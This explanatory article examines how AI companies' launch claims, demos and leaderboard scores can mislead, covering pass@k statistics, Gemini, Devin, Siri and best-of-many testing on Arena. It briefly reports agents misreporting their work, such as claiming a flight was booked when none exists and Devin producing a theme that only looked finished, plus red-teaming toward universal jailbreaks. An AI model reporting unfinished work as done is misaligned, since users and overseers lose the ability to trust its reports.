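# Checking AI companies' capability claims through public testing and independent evaluation

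## What AI companies claim at a launch and who can check it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and each releases new ones several times a year. With every release, the company makes claims about what the model can do. Customers use these claims to choose products, journalists repeat them, and policymakers draw on them when writing rules. The company usually runs most of the tests itself, and it decides which results to publish. Outsiders can check some of the claims, but their access varies widely.

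### The parts of a launch

AI companies usually launch a model with a post on their website, a video or two, a table of test scores, quotations from customers who had early access, and a system card, a document in which the developer reports the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic used all of these to launch Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its post has a table comparing Fable 5 with rival models, a time-lapse video of the model playing Pokémon FireRed from start to finish, and selected comments from early customers. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* has much the same form, with the test methods in a separate document.

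OpenAI also held a press briefing when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended it by welcoming reporters to the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Axios took the title of its report, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), from his remark. The most striking number was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's predecessor had scored 7.8%. A headline result is a figure like this 99.9%, which leads the announcement and which the press then repeats.

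### What lies behind a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Some benchmarks are lists of exam questions. Others give a job to an agent, a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a web browser. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for engineers, calls each attempt at a task a trial, the full record of the attempt the transcript, and the state of the world afterwards the outcome. The transcript and the outcome may not match. For example, a booking agent may end by reporting that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

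The harness is the software around the model that sets its tools, memory, prompts and limits during a test. Every agent test uses one, so an agent's score measures the model and the harness together.

Contamination can also make a benchmark score misleading. Models are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text may include the benchmark's questions and answers. A high score may then reflect memory more than skill. The usual protection is a held-out set of tasks that the developer never receives and so cannot train or tune the model on. Unpublished data gives some of the same protection. For example, Anthropic used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics to test Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell.

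### Four kinds of claim

Launch announcements mix four kinds of claim: that the model did something once, that it does it at a stated rate, that it does it better than a named rival, and that people can safely rely on it. The Fable 5 post contains all four. The video shows one completed game of FireRed. In a drug-design study, nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates, which is a rate. Anthropic also calls the model state-of-the-art on nearly all the benchmarks it tested, and the post's opening sentence describes the model as safe for general use. Each kind of claim needs different evidence, but readers can easily let their confidence in one increase their confidence in the next. To see the differences, suppose a company launches an agent that books travel.

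The launch video shows the agent booking a trip from Lisbon to Osaka, with two connections and a hotel, inside a budget. To back up the claim that the agent did this once, the company needs the transcript, the actual reservations and an honest account of any help that staff gave. One success is enough to support that claim, but it doesn't show how often the agent fails. Customers' stories also tend to describe a single success. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 had carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, when a team would have needed over two months by hand. The migration happened, but the two months are an estimate because no team did the same work by hand.

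Next the company states that the agent books 75% of trips correctly. This figure depends on the failures as much as the successes, so a reader needs to know how many trips the agent attempted, where those trips came from, and what counted as correct. Suppose the agent got 30 out of 40 trips right. Even if those 40 are a fair sample of what travellers want, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 60% to 86%.

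The definition of success moves the number further. Take an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. Anthropic gives the chance that it succeeds three times running as 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The company could truthfully print 98%, 75% or 42% for the same agent, so long as it stated which quantity it meant. (The arithmetic assumes that all trips are equally hard. If the agent always manages three trips in four and never manages the fourth, all three figures come out at 75%.)

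A rival's agent then booked 28 of 40 trips, or 70%. This result doesn't show whether the new agent is better, because the 95% margin of error on the five-point difference is about 20 points either way. Testing both agents on more trips, and on the same ones, would help. The test conditions also need to be equal. In internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical jobs, Anthropic found a gap of six percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Published tables don't always compare results under equal conditions, though the small print may disclose this. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a November 2026 successor, lists Anthropic's 76.3% beside OpenAI's 61% on one cybersecurity benchmark, although each lab's scores come from different tasks, according to a footnote below the table.

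Last, the company tells businesses that they can hand their travel to the agent. Before giving it a company card, a firm needs to know the agent's success rate on the firm's own trips, which may be very different from the benchmark's. It also needs to know how the agent fails, because stopping to ask for help delays a booking by a few minutes, while booking the wrong date and reporting success may lose the firm a client. Some behaviour is hard to classify as success or failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. The benchmark counted this as a failure, and an airline might too.

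Safety figures can be hard to use when they give only a relative rate. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, a September 2026 post for business customers, OpenAI supports the case for relying on Astra by reporting that it produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1 on OpenAI's internal test of computer use. If Claude Fable 5.1 goes wrong in one job in ten, Astra goes wrong in about one in 40. If Claude Fable 5.1 goes wrong in one job in a thousand, Astra goes wrong in about one in 4,000. A business would want to know the actual rates, but the post gives only the ratio.

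*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces checking a claim to three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the company test, and do the two match? The guide distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which no test can. A high arithmetic score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it is intelligent. In launch posts, companies often go from narrow test results to words like "reasoning".

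### From papers to posts

Company researchers used to publish more of their work at academic conferences, where referees read a paper before publication. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. The paper suggests that as AI became more profitable, companies may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products.

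Companies also disclose less about the models themselves. Stanford HAI notes that frontier labs, which build the most advanced models, have stopped reporting parameter counts, the standard measure of a model's size. Peer review of major models is rare. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed study of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CGTN reported that R1 was the first major large language model to go through peer review (*DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*, 2025). People had been using R1 for about eight months by then, since DeepSeek released it in January.

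As far as scores go, the public lost less in this shift than one might think, because referees seldom rerun experiments and plenty of refereed results do not hold up on a second try. Coakley and colleagues draw on an earlier replication study that reproduced six of seven papers whose authors shared both code and data, but only five of 15 whose authors shared data alone. They estimate from these small numbers that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, so the figure is rough. Other researchers can rebuild the method described in a paper if they have the details and the computing power, while anyone with access to a newly launched product can put questions to it the same day. Outsiders have lost much of the explanation of how the model works and what went into it, including the information they would need to rule out contamination, but they can often test the model itself.

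### Who can test a model, and when

A result is first-party if the developer measured and reported it, and third-party if somebody else measured it. Five groups can produce results, and their access differs a good deal.

| Who | When | What they can see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | From training onwards | Every version, with and without safeguards; training data; all transcripts | Independence |
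| Early testers | Days or weeks before launch | A late version, on their own work | Other versions; training data |
| Contracted evaluators | Mostly before launch | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes with safeguards off | Control over time and access |
| Government bodies | Before launch by agreement, and afterwards | Much the same, with state expertise in areas such as weapons | Training data; often time |
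| The public | From general release, often in stages | The released product, on any task | Versions without safeguards; the developer's harness and records |

The developer chooses the early testers. Fortune (2025) reported that a group of "Alpha customers", including the legal AI firm Harvey and the note-taking company Notion, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for several weeks before launch, and that OpenAI then relayed their praise. When Astra came out, a user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* asked how to get early access to such models, and another suggested having 100,000 followers. These testers may report accurately what they saw. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, stated in OpenAI's post that Astra had the best performance yet on its internal benchmark. This is technically a third-party result, but OpenAI selected the quotation, and outsiders cannot run the benchmark.

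Evaluators under contract and government bodies often look for ways around a model's safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. In over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, a result Anthropic disclosed in its launch post. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment at AI companies, the results of such work reach the public mostly through system cards and related publications, and the cards often give little detail about method.

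Members of the public can choose their own tasks, but they get access last and may get a different product. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying users within days. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote *GPT‑6 Astra* on launch day without having tried the model, and had little to go on beyond OpenAI's self-reported benchmarks. The public got Fable 5 on the first day, but Anthropic's safeguards pass cybersecurity requests, and most of those on biology and chemistry, to an older model. Only a small group of approved organisations got Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity safeguards. Similarly, the cybersecurity and protein-design rows in the Fable 5.2 table give scores for Mythos 5.2, so a customer who buys Fable 5.2 cannot reproduce them.

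Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says that when outsiders can test the leading models, their results do not always match the developers' numbers.

### True claims that mislead

In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the safety researcher Chan (2024) concluded that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, but that the headline claims above them often mislead. In one of Chan's examples, the 2024 launch of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic reported that Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure was genuine, but it dated from March 2023, and OpenAI had since released better versions. Opus trailed one of those versions on more than half of the benchmarks that Chan could compare. Chan still did not think Anthropic's choice was unreasonable, because the company had used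 OpenAI's own published numbers. Chan also thought from experience that Opus probably was slightly better. Companies update their models without much notice, and even researchers at other labs struggle to pick the right version for a comparison.

Developers also have honest reasons to be selective about what they publish. A post that printed every transcript would be too long for most readers, and a benchmark on which all recent models score near 100% hardly helps anyone choose between them. Companies do publish some results in which a competitor wins. In the Fable 5.2 table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Anthropic's model on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. Examples are meant to show what is new. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra helper tools, and Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone, so a film of that game was a sensible choice and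 shows the change better than a task the old models could already do. But because the example was chosen to show a new ability, it is a poor guide to how the model does on an ordinary task.

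## Why a genuine demonstration can give a false impression

In a demonstration, the developer chooses and shows an example of a model doing a task. The demonstration can be genuine, meaning the model really produced what appears on the screen, and still mislead viewers about how well the model works, because they see one success without seeing how the company arrived at it.

### From the task to the finished video

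Suppose the company behind the travel agent from the previous section wants a one-minute film of the agent at work. Staff pick the trip, and perhaps also which of several versions of the model to film. They know from testing what the agent handles well, so they choose Lisbon to Osaka and avoid anything with a night train. A viewer who sees the agent manage two connections and a hotel then assumes it can manage a return flight to Madrid. That is a poor guess about an AI model, though it would be a fair one about a human travel agent, because people who can do a hard job can usually do easier ones of the same kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that models good enough for top programming contests still fail at things like counting the mugs in a picture.

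Next, staff run the agent. On the first take it books the wrong date, on the second it stalls at the payment page, and on the third it works. The company films all three but shows only the third. Anyone who sees one take tends to assume there was only one, but they need to know how many attempts the company made.

Editing then cuts 40 minutes down to one, which makes the agent look faster than it is. It also removes the mistakes the agent recovered from, which would have shown viewers how close it came to failing. A voice-over can misrepresent the task too, if the narrator asks a short question where staff actually typed three paragraphs of instructions.

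When a company films an AI agent using an airline's site, someone first had to write the agent's instructions, probably after other versions had failed. A person may also have logged in to the site or told the agent to try again when it got stuck. If the film shows none of this, viewers credit the agent with work that a person did.

Staff can do all this without telling a lie, and often for good reasons. Nobody wants to watch a progress bar.

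### What one success is worth

A successful demonstration proves that the agent's success rate on that task is above zero, but it gives little evidence of how high the rate is. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time and staff film ten takes. The chance of getting at least one good take is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly produce one too, so the film hardly helps a viewer tell the two agents apart. A single take that the company had promised to publish regardless of the result would be better evidence, because the more reliable agent is 4.5 times as likely to succeed.

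Researchers use two measures to keep possibility and frequency apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every try has the same chance of success p, and one try doesn't affect the next, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The previous section's figures for three booking attempts, 98% and 42%, are therefore pass@3 and pass^3 respectively. The two measures are equal for a single attempt, and the gap between them widens as the number of attempts increases.

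| Success rate on one try | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes out of ten (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Someone making a film lives in the middle column, and a customer with ten trips to book lives in the one on the right.

Even when nobody has selected the successes, a short run of them is compatible with a high failure rate. If an outsider chooses ten trips at random, an agent that fails 26% of the time will still get all ten right about once in 20 attempts, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. Ten straight successes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 straight successes to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

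The same arithmetic should make people more forgiving of failures on stage. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes eight tasks in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so a company that demonstrates a good product live on eight tasks will probably see it fail at least once. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to record demonstrations in advance.

### Google's Gemini video

Google announced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. A person draws, plays games and shuffles cups at a table while a voice comments, and it looks like a live conversation about moving pictures. In a note with the video, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), published the same day by a creative director at Google, gives prompts of the kind used for the video, which consisted of still images and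 typed text.

The difference matters most in the cup game. A viewer has to track motion to follow a ball under moving cups. Chen's version began with typed instructions that numbered the three positions and gave Gemini a format for recording where the ball was ("empty, empty, ball"). Two worked examples followed, each with pictures of a swap and the correct new position. Gemini then had to work out a swap for itself, and it answered correctly. This showed a real ability to read a labelled swap from still images after two examples, which is much narrower than the ability to follow a shell game by watching it.

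Gemini first received pictures of the rock, paper and scissors hand gestures one at a time, and it described the fist as a person knocking on a wooden door. When Chen showed it all three together and hinted that this was a game, Gemini identified it as rock, paper, scissors.

Chen also disclosed that Gemini would not always get the cups right and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. Chen wrote of a puzzle with a secret message, "We have gotten Gemini to solve it". This is a pass@k claim (at least one success in k attempts) that doesn't state how many attempts were made.

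Critics soon accused Google of faking the video. The accusation was too strong, because Google had published its method the same day and told developers they would soon be able to try such prompts themselves. But the explanation was in a post for developers, and far more people watch a launch video than read such a post. The video misled viewers mainly through its editing and by leaving out the typed hints and worked examples that had made the tasks easier.

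### Devin and the freelance job

In March 2024 Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin, with a post titled *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). The post came with videos in which Devin builds a website, fixes bugs and trains a model. In one, Devin takes on a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Wu wrote of such jobs that Devin "could do those too".

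A programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs compared the Upwork video with the original advertisement. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client asked for detailed instructions for running some existing image-recognition models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence of the advertisement, without the request for instructions, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin got the models running and wrote a report, which wasn't what the client had asked for. It also repaired a bug on camera, but in a file it had written itself. The search box in the video contained the words "road damage", which suggests that Cognition had looked for a suitable job. The programmer needed about 30 minutes to do what the client wanted, while Devin spent many hours on its version.

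Experienced observers expected some selection. In *Introducing Devin*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz assumed by default that the company had cherry-picked all of its demonstrations. But viewers who know that a demonstration was selected still can't tell whether the system succeeds 80% or 8% of the time.

Independent testing had to wait until outsiders could use Devin, which Cognition later sold for $500 a month, as Tangermann reported in *Blame Devin*. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) of the research lab Answer.AI describe giving Devin 20 tasks from their team's own work. It succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

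The first task was to copy data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation, guided its user through setting up the accounts and finished in about an hour. Another early task, building a tool to check the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, also went well. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported that every task succeeded. Devin then spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service doesn't support, and invented features that the service didn't have. When asked for a new visual theme for a web page, it produced a page that looked right and would have passed for a success on video, but somebody then changed the theme and found that this had no effect and that the colours were the defaults. The team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, so users can't simply keep to the tasks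 that the agent does well.

Twenty tasks from one team make a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in 20 runs from about 3% to 38%, and several of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that few other teams use. Still, anyone who had read the whole launch post could have expected a result like this. Below the videos, Wu reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from open-source projects. The best earlier system had resolved 1.96%, so this was a large advance, but Devin still failed about six times out of seven. An agent with that success rate has a 78% chance of solving at least one of ten randomly chosen issues, and one success is enough for a video. The benchmark figure gave readers a far better idea of what to expect than the videos did, although its closeness to Answer.AI's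 15% is partly luck because the tasks were different.

Devin has since improved. In its performance review for 2025, Cognition reported that the rate at which customers accepted Devin's code changes had doubled over the year.

### The Siri that did not ship

Apple's case had larger consequences, because people bought phones. At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple showed a version of its voice assistant Siri that could draw on a user's own messages and apps. A user could ask "When is Mom's flight landing?", and Siri would find the flight in an email or a text and check it against live tracking data. Apple advertised these features with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025, it told journalists that the features would take longer than it had thought. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) printed the statement in full.

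John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, explained why getting this Siri feature to work on a film set is far from having a product. Siri has to identify the current trip, ignore an email about a 2019 flight, and look up the right flight, and it has to do so every time. A user who drives to the airport on a wrong answer may arrive three hours late. The most relevant measure for such a feature is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, over months of daily use.

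Gruber called the demonstration a concept video, but Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told the Wall Street Journal that Apple had filmed "real working software, with a real large language model", as MacRumors reported. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, Federighi said that a first version was working shortly before the conference and that Apple was highly confident of delivering it by December, or by spring at the latest. He said engineers then spent months improving it, found that its design would never reach the quality customers expected, and moved to a second design. If Federighi's account is right, this is the clearest of the three cases, because the software worked and Apple believed in it, yet the success on film didn't show that Apple could make the feature dependable.

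Willison (2025) drew attention to another of Gruber's observations, that Apple went on to ship all the Apple Intelligence features it had demonstrated to journalists in person, but delayed those it had shown only on video. A company can't edit an in-person demonstration and has little chance to repeat one that goes wrong, so it will tend to show the press only what works most of the time.

Buyers sued Apple, claiming it had misled them into paying more for their iPhones, and in May 2026 Apple agreed to settle for $250 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that about 37 million devices were involved. Apple admitted no fault, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026), which also reported that Apple would unveil the new Siri that June, two years after the demonstration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of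 California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 17 July, sets a presumptive payment of $25 per device, with a cap of $95. The settlement covers people who bought an iPhone 16 model or either iPhone 15 Pro model in the US between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reports that the court has since brought the final approval hearing forward to 24 February 2027. No court has ruled on whether the demonstration or the advertisements were deceptive, and no court will do so in this case if the settlement goes through.

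### The ceiling and the floor

Models have improved enormously since these videos, but they still sometimes fail at tasks they can do. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built Humanity's First Exam to measure this inconsistency. They collected AI blunders that had spread on social media, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel got it wrong and at least three out of four people solved it without tools. They gave each question three close variants, with changes to details such as names or layout. The final exam has 136 of these four-question families, or 544 questions in total, and 18 models answered each question six times.

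Six answers are enough to estimate both pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is right, and pass^4, the chance that all four are. If a model gets five of the six right, its single-try score, pass@1, is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of its answers must include a correct one. But its pass^4 is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four answers leave out the wrong one.

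The most lenient score for a whole family requires at least one of the 16 answers (four per variant) to be correct, and the strictest requires all 16 to be correct.

| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
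| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide what it can do consistently. The models barely differ at their best. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least consistent of the 18, comes within about a point of the top model on the lenient score, so a film of one correct answer from each would make them look alike.

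The results also show that the simple formula for pass^k fails when errors are not random. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a 97.8% chance of being right would give it four correct answers in a row 91% of the time. The actual figure was 97.5%, because nearly all its errors came from a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Repeating a question would therefore rarely expose Astra's weaknesses, but changing the question might. A developer who knew those few questions could also leave them out of a demonstration and film the rest in one take.

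These scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models had failed, just as a company picks tasks that its model can do, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished. It is also unclear whether people would do better on the strict score. The human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested their consistency. A person with a 90.8% chance on each question would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

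### What demonstrations are good for

A demonstration is good evidence when people want to know whether a machine can do something at all, because one success settles the question, however many attempts came before it. One success is also enough when others can inspect the result for themselves, as with a mathematical proof. Retries do little harm when results are easy to check. A programmer with good automatic tests can run a coding agent ten times and keep a version that passes, so an agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts delivers working code 89% of the time, at up to ten times the cost. For dangerous abilities, pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) is the prudent measure, because one success can cause harm even after many failures.

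AI models can often do reliably next year what they can do only sometimes this year. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7% of the families in Humanity's First Exam, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 73.7%. Kelly and colleagues expect the hardest tasks that models can do today to become tasks they can do reliably. Someone planning several years ahead may therefore learn more from an impressive film than from a table of current failure rates. Federighi defended the early Siri announcement on similar grounds, saying that the world wanted a complete picture of where Apple was going with AI.

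A film of a working feature doesn't show when the feature will be ready, and refining the filmed version doesn't always make it good enough. Apple's engineers worked for months on a version of Siri that could already do the demonstrated task, but they eventually had to switch to a different design.

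## Testing many versions in private and publishing the best score

An AI company can test several versions of a model, see how each one scores, and publish only the highest score. A private variant is a version that a developer tests before release without having to publish the result. The best-documented cases come from Arena, a website where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers. AI companies often quote Arena's ranking when they launch models.

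### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. Every AI model gets a rating, R, and model A should beat model B with probability

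1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the battles between them. A model with a 22-point lead should win about 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. If a model wins about half its battles, the standard error of its win rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes. Near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about six after 3,000. These figures are rough because they ignore ties and the uncertainty in the opponents' ratings.

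Developers can also enter unreleased models. Under Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), the site gives such a model an anonymous label and enters it in ordinary battles. Testing continues until the rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then sends the developer the result privately and removes the model from the site. A developer may test several variants, but the leaderboard lists only models the public can use. Readers therefore never see the ratings of the variants the developer dropped or learn how many there were.

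### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each gets 1,000 votes. Each rating then has a standard error of 11 points. Any one version has a 16% chance of scoring more than 11 points above its true rating, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 99%. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, it will almost always overstate that version's true rating.

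Each rating is the true rating plus an error. The errors average zero, but the largest of several errors is above zero on average. With two versions, the higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error σ, the gap averages 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The higher rating is therefore too high by half of that on average, 0.56σ, or about six points here.

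With N versions, the probability that all the errors stay below some value x is Φ(x/σ)^N, where Φ(x/σ) is the probability that a single error does. The average of the largest error then follows:

expected excess = σ × m_N,

where m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions m_N is 2.00, so the best rating is about 22 points too high.

| Equally good versions tested | m_N | Average excess after 1,000 votes each | Average excess after 3,000 votes each |
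|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the excess in the best score comes from the first few versions. Testing 50 versions instead of 27 adds only three points, even with just 1,000 votes per version. Collecting four times as many votes per version halves the excess, however many versions there are.

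Better scoring methods can also reduce the noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied tests in which AI models act as the judges. Results vary with the judge and the wording of the instructions, so a test that uses only one of each leaves that noise in the score. Using Arena data, Messing estimated that averaging over such choices cuts the room for gaming by roughly 43%.

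If the winner is rescored using only new votes, the excess disappears on average. The developer's choice is unrelated to the errors in the new votes, so those errors average zero. Adding new votes to the old ones only reduces the excess. If the winning version from the example gets another 1,000 votes, for 2,000 in total, its score is still about 11 points too high. After 9,000 more, the excess is about two points.

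### Luck and real differences

In practice some versions are better than others, so the developer has good reason to pick the one with the best score. If the versions' true ratings vary with a standard deviation of τ, the best score will be, on average, m_N × √(τ² + σ²) above the average for all the versions. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead comes from real differences between the versions, and the rest comes from luck.

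If τ and σ are both 11 points, the best of 27 versions scores about 31 points above the average, and half of that lead is real. If τ is 22 points and σ stays at 11, the best version scores about 49 points above the average, with 39 points from real differences and ten from luck. The more the versions truly differ, the more the developer gains by testing them and the less the winning score overstates the version's ability. Customers also benefit if they get the winning version and want the same things from it as Arena's voters.

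The versions' errors may also be correlated. On a fixed benchmark, all of them answer the same questions, so a set of questions that happens to suit one will probably suit the others. If any two errors have correlation ρ, one can write each error as

σ × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × u),

where Z is luck that all the versions share and u is the version's own. Shared luck raises or lowers every score equally and averages zero, so a developer gains nothing from it by picking the best version. That leaves

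expected excess = σ × m_N × √(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.75 between the versions' errors halves the excess, from 22 points to 11 in the Arena example. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that gets 75% right has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The best of 27 equally good versions would score 3.9 points too high if their errors were independent, or 1.9 points if the correlation were 0.75. On Arena, each version meets different visitors with different requests, so there is little reason to expect much correlation.

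### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies had used private testing on Arena, drawing on records of two million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. Their co-authors came from universities and a non-profit institute, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, later accepted the paper.

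To count private variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They traced 27 anonymous models to Meta, ten to Google and none to academic labs. The 27 from Meta were all from March, shortly before the company launched Llama 4. Arena's separate vision leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the final ratings of these variants, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among them. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation and then ran an experiment on the live site.

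The simulation used a family of versions with an average rating of 1200 and tracked how the highest rating rose as more versions were added. The paper's summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but its main text reports about 50 points from 20. These results are inconsistent, because adding versions can't lower the highest rating. The size of the gain depends mainly on how widely the ratings vary. A gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. Both are far larger than the 11 points of noise in a rating after 1,000 votes, so on Arena most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

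The researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, each with a confidence interval of roughly 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. With intervals that wide, two copies of the same model will differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But the leaderboard was so crowded that a developer free to publish the higher rating instead of the lower one would have gained four places without improving the model.

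They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1097 (interval 1072 to 1126) and the other 1059 (interval 1036 to 1077), with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real. Each experiment had only two versions, so neither gives a good estimate of how much testing 27 versions would raise the best score.

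Private variants can also help a developer because Arena shares conversation data with the companies whose unreleased models it tests. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. In their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant and limit how many a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

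### Arena's reply

Arena answered that the simulated gains were unrelated to its actual votes, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of ratings themselves. Arena simulated identical submissions itself, starting from real data, and found an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula above gives 14 points for this case, so Arena's figure is plausible. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in the current policy, the excess would be larger.

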